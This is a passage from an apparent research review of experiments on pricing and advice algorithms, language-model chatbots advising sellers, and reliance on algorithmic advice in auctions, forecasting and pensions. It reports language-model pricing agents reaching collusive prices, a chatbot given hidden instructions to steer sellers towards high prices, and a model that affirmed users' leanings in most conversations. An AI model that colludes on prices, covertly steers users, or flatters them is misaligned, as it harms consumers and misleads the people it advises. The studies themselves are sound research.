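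The clearest evidence that the advice influenced participants comes from the first period, when they had no experience of the market. According to the fitted curves, firms without advice began about 10 units from the equilibrium on average, while firms with advice began 19 to 27 units from it, in the direction of the high recommendation. Following the advice cost them money. The forecasting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, so the poor early advice may have made participants more sceptical of the better advice that came later.

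After that, the evidence is mixed. The average distance between output and collusive advice was about 6.5 units, and it did not shrink over the 25 periods. The distance from shared advice stayed at around 8. The gap narrowed significantly only with individualized equilibrium advice, from about 8 units to about 5. Noise in the recommendations explains little of these distances, since a participant who ignored the noise and otherwise followed the formula perfectly would have been only 1.6 units away on average.

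The distance between firms' output and the advice stayed at 6.5 units, which is hard to describe as convergence. The averages were much closer. Firms produced 21.5 units on average, so the software's average collusive recommendation was 41.25 − 21.5, or about 19.8. Firms therefore produced only 1.7 units more than the advice on average, although a typical firm was several units above or below it. The collusive advice seems to have shifted average output without making people copy it.

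Equilibrium advice had a similar limitation. By the end, firms with individualized equilibrium advice produced almost exactly the equilibrium quantity on average, but the fitted curve suggests that individual choices were still about 6.5 units away from it, compared with almost 10 at the start for firms without advice. Rebholz and colleagues found that advice made output converge faster to the equilibrium, but part of this was recovery from the first recommendation, which had pushed firms away from it.

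### Individualized and shared advice

By the end, firms with shared equilibrium advice were producing 2.5 units more than those with individualized equilibrium advice, and only slightly less than those with no advice. The 2.5-unit gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Rebholz and colleagues put more weight on their finding that output converged significantly faster towards individualized advice than towards shared advice. They suggest that individualized advice may have been better, or that people may have felt it was more their own.

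Individualized advice is only slightly better than shared advice in this market. Shared advice is right for a firm whose output equals the group's average. A firm that produced 10 units more than average gets a recommendation 5 units below its own best response, and following it reduces the firm's profit by 25 per period if rivals don't change their output. That loss is small compared with the equilibrium profit of 613, so a participant would struggle to notice it while the price was changing for other reasons.

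The formula may partly explain the faster convergence. Suppose a group produces the equilibrium total of 74.25 units, but one firm always makes 30 and another always makes 19.5. If everyone ignores the advice and repeats last period's output, the first firm will see a shared recommendation of 24.75 or an individualized one of about 27.4. The individualized number is only half as far from its actual output, because a firm that produces a lot faces rivals that produce less, which makes its best response higher. The gap is also halved for the firm that makes 19.5 units.

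As total output settles near the equilibrium, differences between firms make up more of the remaining distance, and the individualized formula halves those differences. The distance can therefore shrink faster with individualized advice even if nobody reads the advice. Comparing final output avoids this flaw, but the comparison is too imprecise to show that individualized advice had more influence.

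A direct test would measure how much firms change their output in response to the random noise that the software already added to its recommendations. The noise is unrelated to market events, so if firms produce more when it raises the recommendation, they must be responding to the advice.

### Restraint without a threat

Firms that hold output down together usually need a way to deter any one of them from producing more. Hunold and Werner's theory-based algorithm recommended low prices for three rounds after any firm undercut. In the quantity experiment, the collusive software instead accommodated a firm that expanded. The expansion lowered the other two firms' best responses, and the software advised them to cut output.

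A firm that understood this could exploit rivals who followed the collusive advice. If both rivals followed it exactly and the firm produced 66 units every period, their output would fall to 5.5 units each. The firm would earn 1,452 per period, almost twice the 766 that each firm earns when all three produce 20.6 units, and its rivals would earn 121 each.

Participants couldn't have planned this, because they didn't know that their advice was biased and, with individualized advice, couldn't see what the software had recommended to their rivals. They also had little reason to suspect a problem. At 20.6 units each, a firm that follows the collusive advice instead of playing its true best response gives up 68 per period, or about 8% of what it could earn. In the price game, a seller who followed the advice could lose the entire sale. That difference may explain why the biased advice kept some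 of its influence in the quantity market, while its influence on prices faded quickly.

Rebholz and colleagues tested shared equilibrium advice but not shared collusive advice, so they cannot tell whether biased advice works better when rivals see it too. A firm that knows its rivals have also received a low recommendation might be more willing to limit its output, because it expects them to do the same. But that expectation also gives it a reason to produce more. If a participant sees a shared recommendation of 20 and expects both rivals to follow it, her best response is to produce 29.5. The results for shared equilibrium advice don't show which effect would be stronger, because a firm that expects its rivals to follow equilibrium advice does best by following it too.

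Participants also knew that the game would end after 25 periods. In the last period, a firm has no future cooperation to protect, so it should play its best response. If everyone expects that, firms have no reason to limit output in period 24 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Standard theory therefore predicts the equilibrium quantity throughout, because threats to punish higher output later are not credible. The low output in the collusive condition must have had another cause, most likely that participants thought following the advice was in their own interest. An experiment with a random ending could test whether biased advice also helps firms that would lose future cooperation by producing more.

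## Does a chatbot adviser make sellers more or less competitive?

In the experiments so far, software gave people its advice as a number. Rebholz and colleagues told participants that the advice would vary as ChatGPT's does, but a formula produced it and participants could not ask questions. A seller with a real chatbot can describe her plan and ask what is wrong with it. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, gave sellers a chatbot adviser in a price market. The chatbot on its own made no detectable difference to prices, but a few lines of text warning about price wars raised them by about a fifth.

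### Sellers who write rules

In December 2025, 966 people from the recruitment platform Prolific played as sellers in 483 fixed pairs. The market imitated Amazon's "Buy Box", which goes to one seller at a time. In each round, a single buyer bought from the cheaper seller, and a coin flip settled ties. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, and the sellers had no costs. If both sellers charge 2, they earn an average of 1 each per round. If both charge 10, they earn an average of 5 each.

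Participants wrote rules to set these prices, rather than choosing a price each round, using a dashboard modelled on the repricing tools that online sellers use. Each seller chose an opening price, a rule for what to do after making the last sale, and another for what to do after losing it. Either rule could keep the current price, set a fixed one, move the seller's own last price by some amount, or set a price relative to the rival's. The seller also decided what should happen if a rule produced a price outside the range from 2 to 10. These choices allow 67,068 different algorithms.

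A computer then ran the two algorithms against each other for 50 rounds, with each taking turns to change its price. Afterwards, both sellers saw the results and could rewrite their rules. Each pair played five of these supergames. The number of rounds was fixed instead of random, but the rules couldn't refer to the round number, so nobody could plan to undercut at the end. The design combines advice with delegation, because sellers could ignore the advice while writing their rules but could not intervene once play began.

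Sellers can sustain a high price by keeping their price after a sale and matching their rival's after losing one. If both open at 10 and follow this rule, each expects to earn 250 over the 50 rounds. A seller who always charges 9 makes every sale until her rival can change price, after one or two rounds. Both then charge 9 for the rest of the game, and she earns about 232. But if both sellers undercut by 1 at every turn, the price falls from 10 to 2 in nine rounds and averages 2.72 over the game.

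### A warning, a chatbot, or both

Some pairs had only the dashboard. Others also saw a nudge, a short text meant to steer their choices. It warned that constantly undercutting the rival could start a "race to the bottom" and lower both sellers' profits. It suggested starting near the maximum price, raising the price after a sale, matching the rival's price after a lost sale instead of undercutting it, and returning to the maximum when the price would otherwise fall too low. It also said the other player had the same information. Hillenbrand and colleagues based the wording on the blogs and help pages of companies that sell repricing software.

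The chatbot ran on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model that Meta released in December 2024. The neutral version was instructed to explain the rules of the market and the trade-offs between strategies. It was to offer complete rules only on request, and then to give two alternatives. The second version included the nudge in its opening message and had hidden instructions to push sellers towards stable, high prices throughout the conversation. From the second supergame on, both versions also received the results of the previous supergame.

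Two more versions combined the nudge with ready-made rules. One had a menu of three: undercut the rival, match the rival, or undercut until the price reaches the bottom and then jump back to 10. The other had a single button for a rule that started at 10 and then matched the rival. Sellers could still write their own rules in both versions.

| | Pairs | Average market price | Profit per seller per round | Sellers using a matching rule |
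|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard only | 88 | 3.43 | 1.72 | 8.1% |
| Neutral chatbot | 71 | 3.52 | 1.76 | 6.5% |
| Nudge | 82 | 4.13 | 2.07 | 12.4% |
| Nudge and chatbot | 78 | 4.15 | 2.08 | 6.5% |
| Nudge and menu | 82 | 4.26 | 2.13 | 23.3% |
| Nudge and matching button | 82 | 5.28 | 2.64 | 40.0% |

All four versions with a nudge had significantly higher prices than the dashboard alone. The neutral chatbot did not raise prices significantly, but a moderate effect is still possible. The estimated rise was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.25, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.4 to a rise of almost 0.6. Adding a chatbot to the nudge changed the average price by 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.6. Hillenbrand and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot would raise prices in both comparisons. By the last supergame, pairs with the neutral chatbot tended, if anything,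 to have lower prices than pairs with only the dashboard.

The comparison between the nudge with and without a chatbot also does not fully isolate the chatbot's effect. Screenshots in the appendix show that sellers who read the nudge on the dashboard were told that their rival had it too. Sellers who read it in the chat saw no such statement, and the screen described the chatbot as a "personal AI consultant", so they could easily have thought that only they had received the advice.

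### Why the nudge lasted

Hillenbrand and colleagues attribute the higher prices to higher opening prices and more lenient rules, which set higher prices across the situations that can arise. For the plain nudge, the opening price seems to matter far more. Their regressions imply that the lower of the two opening prices averaged about 3.5 with only the dashboard and 4.4 with the nudge. About 0.45 of the 0.70 rise in the market price is associated with this difference, and only about 0.04 with more lenient rules. Opening prices were no higher with the neutral chatbot than without it.

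Advice also raised opening prices in the experiments by Hunold and Werner and by Normann and colleagues, but sellers undercut each other within a few rounds. In the dashboard experiment, sellers could not lower a high opening price until the next supergame. This may be why a mild suggestion kept prices up there when explicit recommendations did not in the other experiments, although the markets also differed in other ways.

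The nudge had some effect even when only one seller saw it. Hillenbrand and colleagues took everyone's rules from the first supergame and ran them against the rules of every seller who had only the dashboard. The average price was 3.23 when neither seller had seen a nudge. It was 0.33 higher when one had seen the plain nudge and 0.63 higher when one had the matching button. With the neutral chatbot it was 0.05 lower, but this difference was not significant. These prices combine both sellers' earnings, so the nudged seller may not have been the one who gained.

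They also scored each set of rules by dividing its earnings by the most that any rules could have earned against the same rival. Multiplying the two sellers' scores shows how close a pair came to a Nash equilibrium. Pairs with ready-made rules scored higher than those with only the dashboard or the plain nudge. Neither chatbot brought a clear improvement. Profits were most unequal within pairs that had the nudge and the chatbot, possibly because one seller used the chatbot and the other didn't.

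### Who wrote to the chatbot?

By the end of the fifth supergame, 74% of sellers with the neutral chatbot and 65% of those with the nudging one had sent it at least one message. In the fifth supergame itself, only 25% and 19% did. Counting each pair once per supergame, both sellers had used the chatbot by that supergame in only 46% of cases.

Sellers who had written to the chatbot earned 0.21 more per round than those who hadn't (p = 0.21), and their rules scored 6 percentage points higher (p = 0.03). Neither figure measures the effect of the chatbot, because Hillenbrand and colleagues randomly chose which pairs had a chat window, but the sellers chose whether to type in it. Sellers who take the task seriously are more likely to ask for help, and also more likely to write good rules without it. The bias could also run the other way if sellers mostly asked for help after a bad result.

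The randomized comparison sets everyone who had a chat window, including those who ignored it, against everyone who didn't. Researchers often estimate the effect of help on the people who used it by dividing the difference between the groups by the share who used it. This calculation doesn't work in a market, because a seller who never opened the chat may have been affected by a rival who did.

Comparing pairs by how much they chatted has the same flaw. With the neutral chatbot, prices were lower in pairs where both sellers had written to it than in other pairs, while with the nudging chatbot they were higher. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if each chatbot moved prices towards its model's recommendations, but neither is significant.

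### Language models as the sellers

Hillenbrand and colleagues also ran the market with language models in place of people. The models chose from the same rules as the human participants and had nearly the same instructions. Besides Llama, the researchers tested Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, two open-weight models from early 2026. They ran each of these two with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

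Pairs of Llama models set lower prices than people who had only the dashboard. The newer models generally set higher prices, especially with reasoning switched on, and GLM-5 with reasoning had the highest average price in the study. Most of these models started with a high price and then matched their rival's.

The effect was smaller when different models were paired. Across 75 pairs covering every combination, the average price was 3.55, not significantly different from the average for people with only the dashboard. In the 15 pairs where both models used reasoning, it was 5.20, about the same as for people with the matching button. The other 60 pairs averaged about 3.1. Prices in this market seem to be high only when both models use reasoning.

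Other researchers have had language models set prices over repeated rounds without human sellers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. When the researchers added a concern about price wars to an agent's notes, it charged more, much as people did after reading the nudge. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated part of this work with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended 57% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with one prompt, and slightly below the competitive level with another that pointed out that lower prices usually sell more. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found collusion even with a small reasoning model of 7 billion parameters.

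### Why did the neutral chatbot change so little?

Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that Llama's advice may have made sellers more competitive, because Llama sets low prices when it plays against itself. This is possible, but the drop in prices appears only among pairs where both sellers chatted, and it could be due to chance.

The chatbot's instructions may matter as much as the model. Participants read that they could match, undercut or exceed their rival's price, but the chatbot's copy of the rules leaves out matching, the basis of the most successful pricing rules in the experiment. Its instructions also contain a heading that forbids "Collusion or Cheating". The text below it is only about manipulating the experiment, but a language model could easily apply the heading to cooperative pricing. Neither problem affected the models that played the game themselves. The omission can't be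 the whole explanation, because the nudging chatbot did have an instruction to suggest matching, yet sellers used matching rules no more often with it than with the neutral one.

After the first supergame, the neutral chatbot also had instructions to help sellers get more competition or more cooperation, whichever they wanted. Such an adviser can make both kinds of seller better at what they already intended to do without changing the average price.

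An experiment with no market or rivals shows how much a model's advice can differ from its own choices. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human adviser, and some with nobody.

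When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model adapted its advice to each person. It affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. If chatbots treat sellers the same way, the prices a model sets when it makes the decision are a poor guide to the prices it will recommend.

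Participants rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by 0.9 to 1 standard deviation on each measure. But the study found no significant difference in donations, which averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice. The data don't rule out that ChatGPT reduced donations by as much as £10. People who like a chatbot's advice don't necessarily act on it, so a seller's satisfaction with her adviser is weak evidence of how it affects her prices.

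### How much can one older model tell us?

Hillenbrand and colleagues chose Llama-3.3-70B partly because it was fast and cheap, and it was already a year old when the sellers consulted it. Results from it may not generalize, since in their own simulations newer models with reasoning chose very different rules in the same market. In a small pilot with a still newer model, GPT-6-Luna, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of agents settled into collusion in three of five markets, while prices in the other two stayed above the monopoly level.

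A current chatbot might therefore tell a seller to open at 10 and match her rival, which could raise prices even without a nudge. Or it might adapt to her plans, as ChatGPT did with donors, and change little. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Its findings on how much sellers used the chatbot may apply better to current models, because they depend less on the model's quality. A quarter of sellers never wrote to the neutral chatbot, and most of the others soon stopped. But people may return more often to an adviser that is more useful or familiar.

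This appears to be the only experiment so far in which human sellers could consult a language model while competing on price. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, tested whether two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, recommend prices that favour whatever the user's question suggests, but no human seller received the recommendations. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) gave people a language model as an adviser, a coach or a delegate in a game of bargaining over chips. It reports an advantage for delegation and examines how much of that comes from people altering the model's proposals in the other two roles.

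Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya and gave some of them, chosen at random, a business adviser based on GPT-4. They found no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those doing badly declined by about 8%. The researchers attribute the difference to which suggestions the owners picked and how they carried them out, since the two groups asked similar questions and got similar answers. The advice covered running a business in general, so the results don't show whether it made sellers more competitive.

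### When the seller has an adviser of her own

A seller who gets advice from her repricing software can also ask her own chatbot for a second opinion. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) work out what a firm's adviser should recommend when the firm expects users to consult a personal AI as well. In their model, a user estimates an unknown number, and there are no prices or competitors. Her final answer is a weighted average of her first guess, the firm's recommendation and, if she consults it, her personal AI's recommendation.

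Suppose the firm wants her to settle on 100, which is also her own first guess, but it knows that her personal AI will suggest 70. She gives equal weight to her own guess and each recommendation she hears. If she never consults the AI, the firm should recommend 100. If she always does, it should recommend 130, because the average of 100, 130 and 70 is 100. The firm does worse if it doesn't know whether she will consult the AI. If there is an even chance that she will, its best recommendation is about 109, which brings her to about 105 without the AI and 93 with it.

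The firm therefore exaggerates more when she is more likely to consult the AI. It also exaggerates more as she trusts the AI more, but only up to a point. If she follows the AI almost completely, the firm can hardly influence her when she consults it, so a distorted recommendation would mostly mislead her when she doesn't.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online experiment in which 69 participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. They fixed the recommendations in advance and labelled them as coming from the city's AI or a personal AI, so nobody talked to a live chatbot. When participants saw both recommendations, they put a weight of 0.35 on their own first guess, 0.37 on the city's AI and 0.28 on the personal AI in their final forecasts.

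In some rounds, the city's recommendation and the personal AI's missed the true answer by the same amount in opposite directions, so averaging the two would have given the exact answer. The average error was 24.9 in these rounds and 30.3 with ordinary advice, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants couldn't benefit fully from the offsetting errors because they also held on to their first guesses.

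People consulted the personal AI much less often when seeing its advice took slightly more effort. When they had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the advice, they obtained it in 51% of rounds. With ten-character codes, the figure fell to 25%. Over the ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice, and only three obtained it every time.

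In a price market, the firm's problem would be harder. If a repricing company exaggerates its recommendation to offset the chatbots that its customers consult, a seller who doesn't consult one will set her price too high, and any rival who charges less will take her sales.

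## Do bidders, forecasters and investors follow advice?

When a seller rejects a recommended price, it is hard to tell whether she distrusts the advice or expects her rivals to undercut that price. The reason can be easier to identify in auctions, stock forecasts and pension choices, because the quality of the advice often doesn't depend on what other people do.

### Advice that holds whatever rivals do

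In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, everyone submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an object is worth 600 yen to one bidder. The table shows what she gains from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | She bids 500 | She bids 600 | She bids 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 550 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 650 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 750 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

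In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, so a bidder's own bid determines only whether she wins. Suppose the object is worth 600 to her. Bidding 700 instead of 600 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between the two, and then she pays more than the object is worth to her. Bidding 500 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 500 and 600, and then she misses a profit. Bidding her true value is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever her rivals do.

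Most people don't work this out for themselves. In *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2022) tested whether telling them helps. At Osaka University, 111 students bid in groups of three for two identical objects, over 25 rounds with changing opponents. Winners paid their rivals' highest losing bids, so bidding their true values was still the best strategy.

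Before the auction, 63 of the students received a sheet advising them that they would earn the most by bidding their true values, regardless of what others bid. The sheet also asked them to consider whether this was true and left them free to ignore the advice. The advice came from the experimenters, who read it aloud, rather than from software.

Advice raised the share of bids that exactly matched the bidder's value from 20.6% to 46.9% and reduced the share that were too high from 63.4% to 45.3%. The effect lasted, with 46.7% of advised bids matching in the first 13 rounds and 47.2% in the last 12. Recommended prices usually lost much of their influence within a few rounds, but a bidder who follows the auction advice never discovers afterwards that another bid would have earned her more.

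### Understanding or obedience?

Some students may have followed the advice just because the experimenters gave it. To measure this, Masuda and colleagues ran an auction in which winners pay what they bid, with another 141 students, and gave about half of them the same advice. The advice is wrong in this auction because a bidder who values an object at 600 and bids 600 gains nothing by winning. Truthful bidding rose only from 5.8% to 8.3%.

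Masuda and colleagues treat this rise of 2.5 percentage points as the effect of obedience. They subtract it from the 26.3-point rise in the Vickrey auction and attribute the remaining 23.8 points to the advice itself.

The subtraction assumes that students were equally obedient in both auctions, which is doubtful. A student who always bids her true values in the pay-your-bid auction earns nothing. Following the same advice in the Vickrey auction costs her nothing, so she may as well do it even if she doesn't see why it is right. Obedience, or simple trust in the experimenters, could therefore account for more than 2.5 points.

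In the Vickrey auction, advice raised truthful bidding by 31.3 points among students with a perfect score on a quiz about the auction rules and by 16.3 points among the rest. This suggests that understanding mattered, but the gap was not significant in a regression that allowed for lasting differences between individuals. In *Toward an Understanding of Dominated Bidding in a Vickrey Auction Experiment*, Serizawa, Shimada and Tse (2024) put hints about truthful bidding into a quiz before the auction. They concluded that people bid the wrong amount mainly because they don't understand the auction, not because of spite or other feelings towards rival bidders.

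### Software for bidders

Advertising platforms routinely recommend bids to their customers, but very few experiments have studied software that advises bidders. The closest is *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline, 2025), which studied reverse first-price auctions. In these auctions, bidders offer to sell something, and the lowest bidder wins and receives the amount they asked for, much like the price competition in earlier sections. The bidders had dashboards that presented information visually to help them choose a bid.

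Bidders tended to ask for too little. Training improved their bids when the payoff from each bid was certain, but the improvement disappeared when chance again determined the outcome. The researchers interpret this as a preference for being sure of winning.

Such a preference would also affect how sellers respond to recommended prices. Suppose a seller with costs of 20 makes the sale half the time if she asks for 60, and 80% of the time if she asks for 40. Her average profit is 20 if she asks for 60 and 16 if she asks for 40. Software that maximizes her profit should therefore recommend 60, but she may prefer 40 because she dislikes losing the sale, even if she understands and trusts the advice.

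### Paying for forecasts that don't help

Most experiments provide advice for free, but *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured what people would pay for it. In the experiment, 311 students saw one-year charts of stock prices and forecast each price 30 days later. Each forecast earned 20 points minus one point for every percentage point of error.

After forecasting ten prices alone, each student named the most she would pay, from 0 to 10 points, for advice on the same ten charts. A computer then drew a random price for each piece of advice. If the price was no higher than her maximum, she bought the advice at that price. As in a second-price auction, her stated maximum determined whether she bought the advice but not what she paid, so she had no reason to misstate it.

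The researchers randomly assigned each student one source of advice: a machine-learning algorithm, the average forecast of 198 certified analysts, or the average forecast of 233 students. No student saw their source's track record before naming an amount. The table shows the results from the first set of ten charts.

| | Algorithm | Analysts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most they would pay, on average | 4.97 | 4.21 | 3.02 |
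| Weight of advice | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Gain in accuracy with advice, in points | 0.07 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Change in points after paying for it | −3.08 | −2.17 | −1.43 |

Participants valued the algorithm's advice most, the analysts' advice second and the students' forecasts least, the reverse of how much each source helped. Hanaki and colleagues had predicted that participants would pay the most for the analysts' advice. The algorithm's lead over the analysts could be due to chance (p = 0.095), but participants valued both clearly more than the students' forecasts. On average, participants lost money by paying any amount for the algorithm's advice.

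Five points were worth only about 30 yen, so some participants may have paid out of curiosity. In a second experiment, 201 participants first earned the money they could spend on advice. After every round, they also saw the advice, whether or not they had bought it, and how following it would have affected their earnings.

The preference for the algorithm disappeared. In the first round, participants who had read a full description of their source would pay 3.03 points for the algorithm's advice and 3.75 for the analysts'. Those who bought advice gave the analysts' forecasts a weight of 0.71 to 0.77, and the algorithm's 0.59 to 0.62. Even after 20 rounds of feedback, people still paid more for advice than it was worth. They responded mainly to whether advice had made their forecasts more accurate, not to whether the improvement covered the cost. Their own forecasts also improved with practice,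 so the advice helped them less.

If sellers judge software in the same way, their willingness to pay for a repricing tool is weak evidence that it raises their profits.

### Does a track record help?

People might rely on an algorithm more sensibly if they knew how accurate it was. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) tested this in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, with 288 people and the same kind of stock charts. Everyone learned the algorithm's average error, which was 4.9% for a good algorithm and 18.4% for a bad one. Some participants went straight to the task, while others first practised on ten charts and then saw either their own errors or both their own and the algorithm's.

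When participants who hadn't practised could adjust their forecasts freely, they relied on the bad algorithm about as much as the better one. The payment rule gave them reason to distrust the bad one, since a forecast that missed by 4.9% earned 151 points out of 200 and one that missed by 18.4% earned only 16. But someone who has never forecast a stock price may assume that her own errors would be just as large.

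Practice reduced reliance on both algorithms. Participants with the good algorithm relied on it about as much as they should have. Those with the bad one would have done better to ignore it, but they gave it some weight even when they could infer that their own forecasts were better. Tse and colleagues conclude that excessive reliance can be as much of a concern as algorithm aversion.

A seller would find a pricing tool's record even harder to judge. Anyone can eventually check a stock forecast against the actual price, but a seller sees only the profit from the price she charged. She can't see what the recommended price would have earned, which would depend on how her rivals responded.

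### Does competing for a prize change reliance?

*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026) tested whether people rely more on advice when their pay depends on being right. Almost 1,500 participants estimated the nightly prices of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. About a third received no advice. The others gave a first estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their own. Participants received fixed pay, pay for accuracy, or tournament pay based on how well they did compared with others.

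Both kinds of incentive increased reliance on the algorithm. Compared with fixed pay, pay for accuracy raised the weight people gave the advice by 0.14 on the first apartment and by about 0.09 on later ones. The tournament raised it by 0.05 on the first apartment (not significant) and by 0.06 to 0.07 on later ones. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier summary of the experiment by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, cites two studies from 1986 and 1990 as evidence that incentives make people work harder instead of using an algorithm. The results of this experiment contradict those studies.

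The extra reliance didn't reliably make final estimates more accurate, even though people who gave the advice more weight tended to make smaller errors. Differences in how people made their first estimates and used the advice may have hidden a modest improvement.

Some participants learned that their algorithm also drew on five experts on the Vienna property market. This description raised the weight of advice on the first apartment by 0.09 among participants with fixed pay, but made almost no difference among those paid for accuracy. A reassuring description may therefore matter less to sellers whose income depends on their profits than to participants paid a flat fee.

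A tournament also gives people a reason to depart from advice that they believe. Suppose ten people compete for one prize and all see an estimate of €80, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. If they all copy it, each has a one in ten chance of winning. If one of them answers €81 instead, she wins alone whenever the true price is above €80.50, which could be almost half the time. Like a seller who undercuts a shared recommendation, she gains because the others follow it. The smaller effect of tournament pay is consistent with this reasoning, but reliance still rose, so few participants can have fully acted on it.

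### A pension recommendation, with and without a reason

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then revise the allocation. Participants earned a bonus that depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

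In the spring of 2024, half the participants saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o. Both OpenAI models were among the leading systems at the time. Participants didn't know which model had produced their recommendation, so the experiment compares the effects of the advice rather than the models' reputations. Separately, half the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation.

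Choi and colleagues measured how much of the difference between cautious and aggressive advice carried over into people's choices. Across the eleven products in the study, the figure was 37%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 43%. To illustrate the measure, suppose there were only two products, shares and a savings account, and the cautious advice was to put 20% in shares and the aggressive advice 60%. If the two groups put an average of 35% and 50% in shares, then 15 of the 40 points of difference, or 37.5%, would have carried over.

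This is close to a pass-on rate for portfolios. It is cleaner evidence than Hunold and Werner's estimates for prices because Choi and colleagues assigned the recommendations at random, whereas the algorithms in Hunold and Werner reacted to past prices.

The 37% is an average across participants who responded differently. Nineteen per cent changed nothing. Of those who revised their portfolios, 95% moved towards the recommendation, on average covering about half the distance. They also made changes that the AI had not suggested.

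The advice changed how much risk people took. The aggressive recommendation raised the share of money in high-risk products by 13.7 percentage points and the expected annual return by 1.2 points, compared with the cautious one. But it had no detectable effect on participants' expected return per unit of risk.

Overconfidence may explain some of the resistance. Of all participants, 27% believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% were right. People who wrongly believed this moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. Participants reported their beliefs after making their final choice, though, so some may have been justifying a decision to ignore the advice.

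Giving a reason had no detectable effect on pass-through, which was 41% with a reason and 32% without one (p = 0.18). The data are consistent with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 22, so reasons might still matter a good deal. The reason given was also a fairly general paragraph about how the portfolio balanced higher returns against stability.

Explanations can even backfire. Masuda and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Guillen and Hakimov on procedures that match people with places, such as schools. Telling participants that honesty was their best strategy made them more honest, but explaining the procedure in detail made them less so. In Hillenbrand and colleagues' market, the text that raised prices gave the danger of a price war as a reason, but no sellers saw the same suggestions without that reason, so the experiment can't show whether it made a difference.

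Choi and colleagues put the same question to each model 100 times and used the most common portfolio, which came up 32 times with GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times with GPT-4o. Competitors who ask the same chatbot the same question may therefore get different advice.

### When the rival matters

Bidding, forecasting and investing resemble pricing in that people must act without knowing the outcome, have money at stake, and can override the advice. But the tasks differ in how a rival can affect the person who receives the advice.

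| Task | Can a rival's choice affect your payoff? | Can it affect your best choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Stock forecast or pension portfolio | No | No |
| Vickrey auction | Yes | No |
| Price estimate in a tournament | Yes | Yes, if you want to stand out |
| Pay-your-bid auction | Yes | Yes |
| Price competition | Yes | Yes |

A forecaster who uses stock advice badly does not harm other forecasters. In the Vickrey auction, advice that stops a rival from overbidding can lower the price another bidder pays, but it does not change that bidder's best bid. In a price market, the same recommendation can help or hurt a seller, depending on whether her rivals follow it. The weight of 0.8 that students gave to stock forecasts may therefore not apply to sellers who receive a recommended price.

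*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) studied advice in rock–paper–scissors, where the best choice depends on the opponent. Participants played sets of 50 rounds. In the sets with advice, they made a provisional choice, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and then decided whether to switch. The algorithm looked for patterns in the opponent's play, since people rarely choose at random.

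Participants often relied too little on the advice, especially if it had failed in the early rounds. Once they had rejected it, they tended to reject it again, whatever the result. They also rejected it more often when the opponent was an algorithm, which may have been reasonable, because advice that exploits human habits is less useful against a machine.

In pricing, the opponent may have the reverse effect. Gill and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Schauer and Schnurr with two competing sellers. Algorithmic advice influenced people's prices when the competitor was an algorithm but not when it was a person. This may be because advice about a predictable rival is easier to trust.

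When participants in the rock–paper–scissors experiment had advice against a human opponent, the opponent had none. They had to predict the opponent's next move, but not how he would respond to a recommendation. A seller whose rival uses the same pricing software has to consider how the rival will respond to its recommendation every time she sets a price.

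## Do managers follow price recommendations at work?

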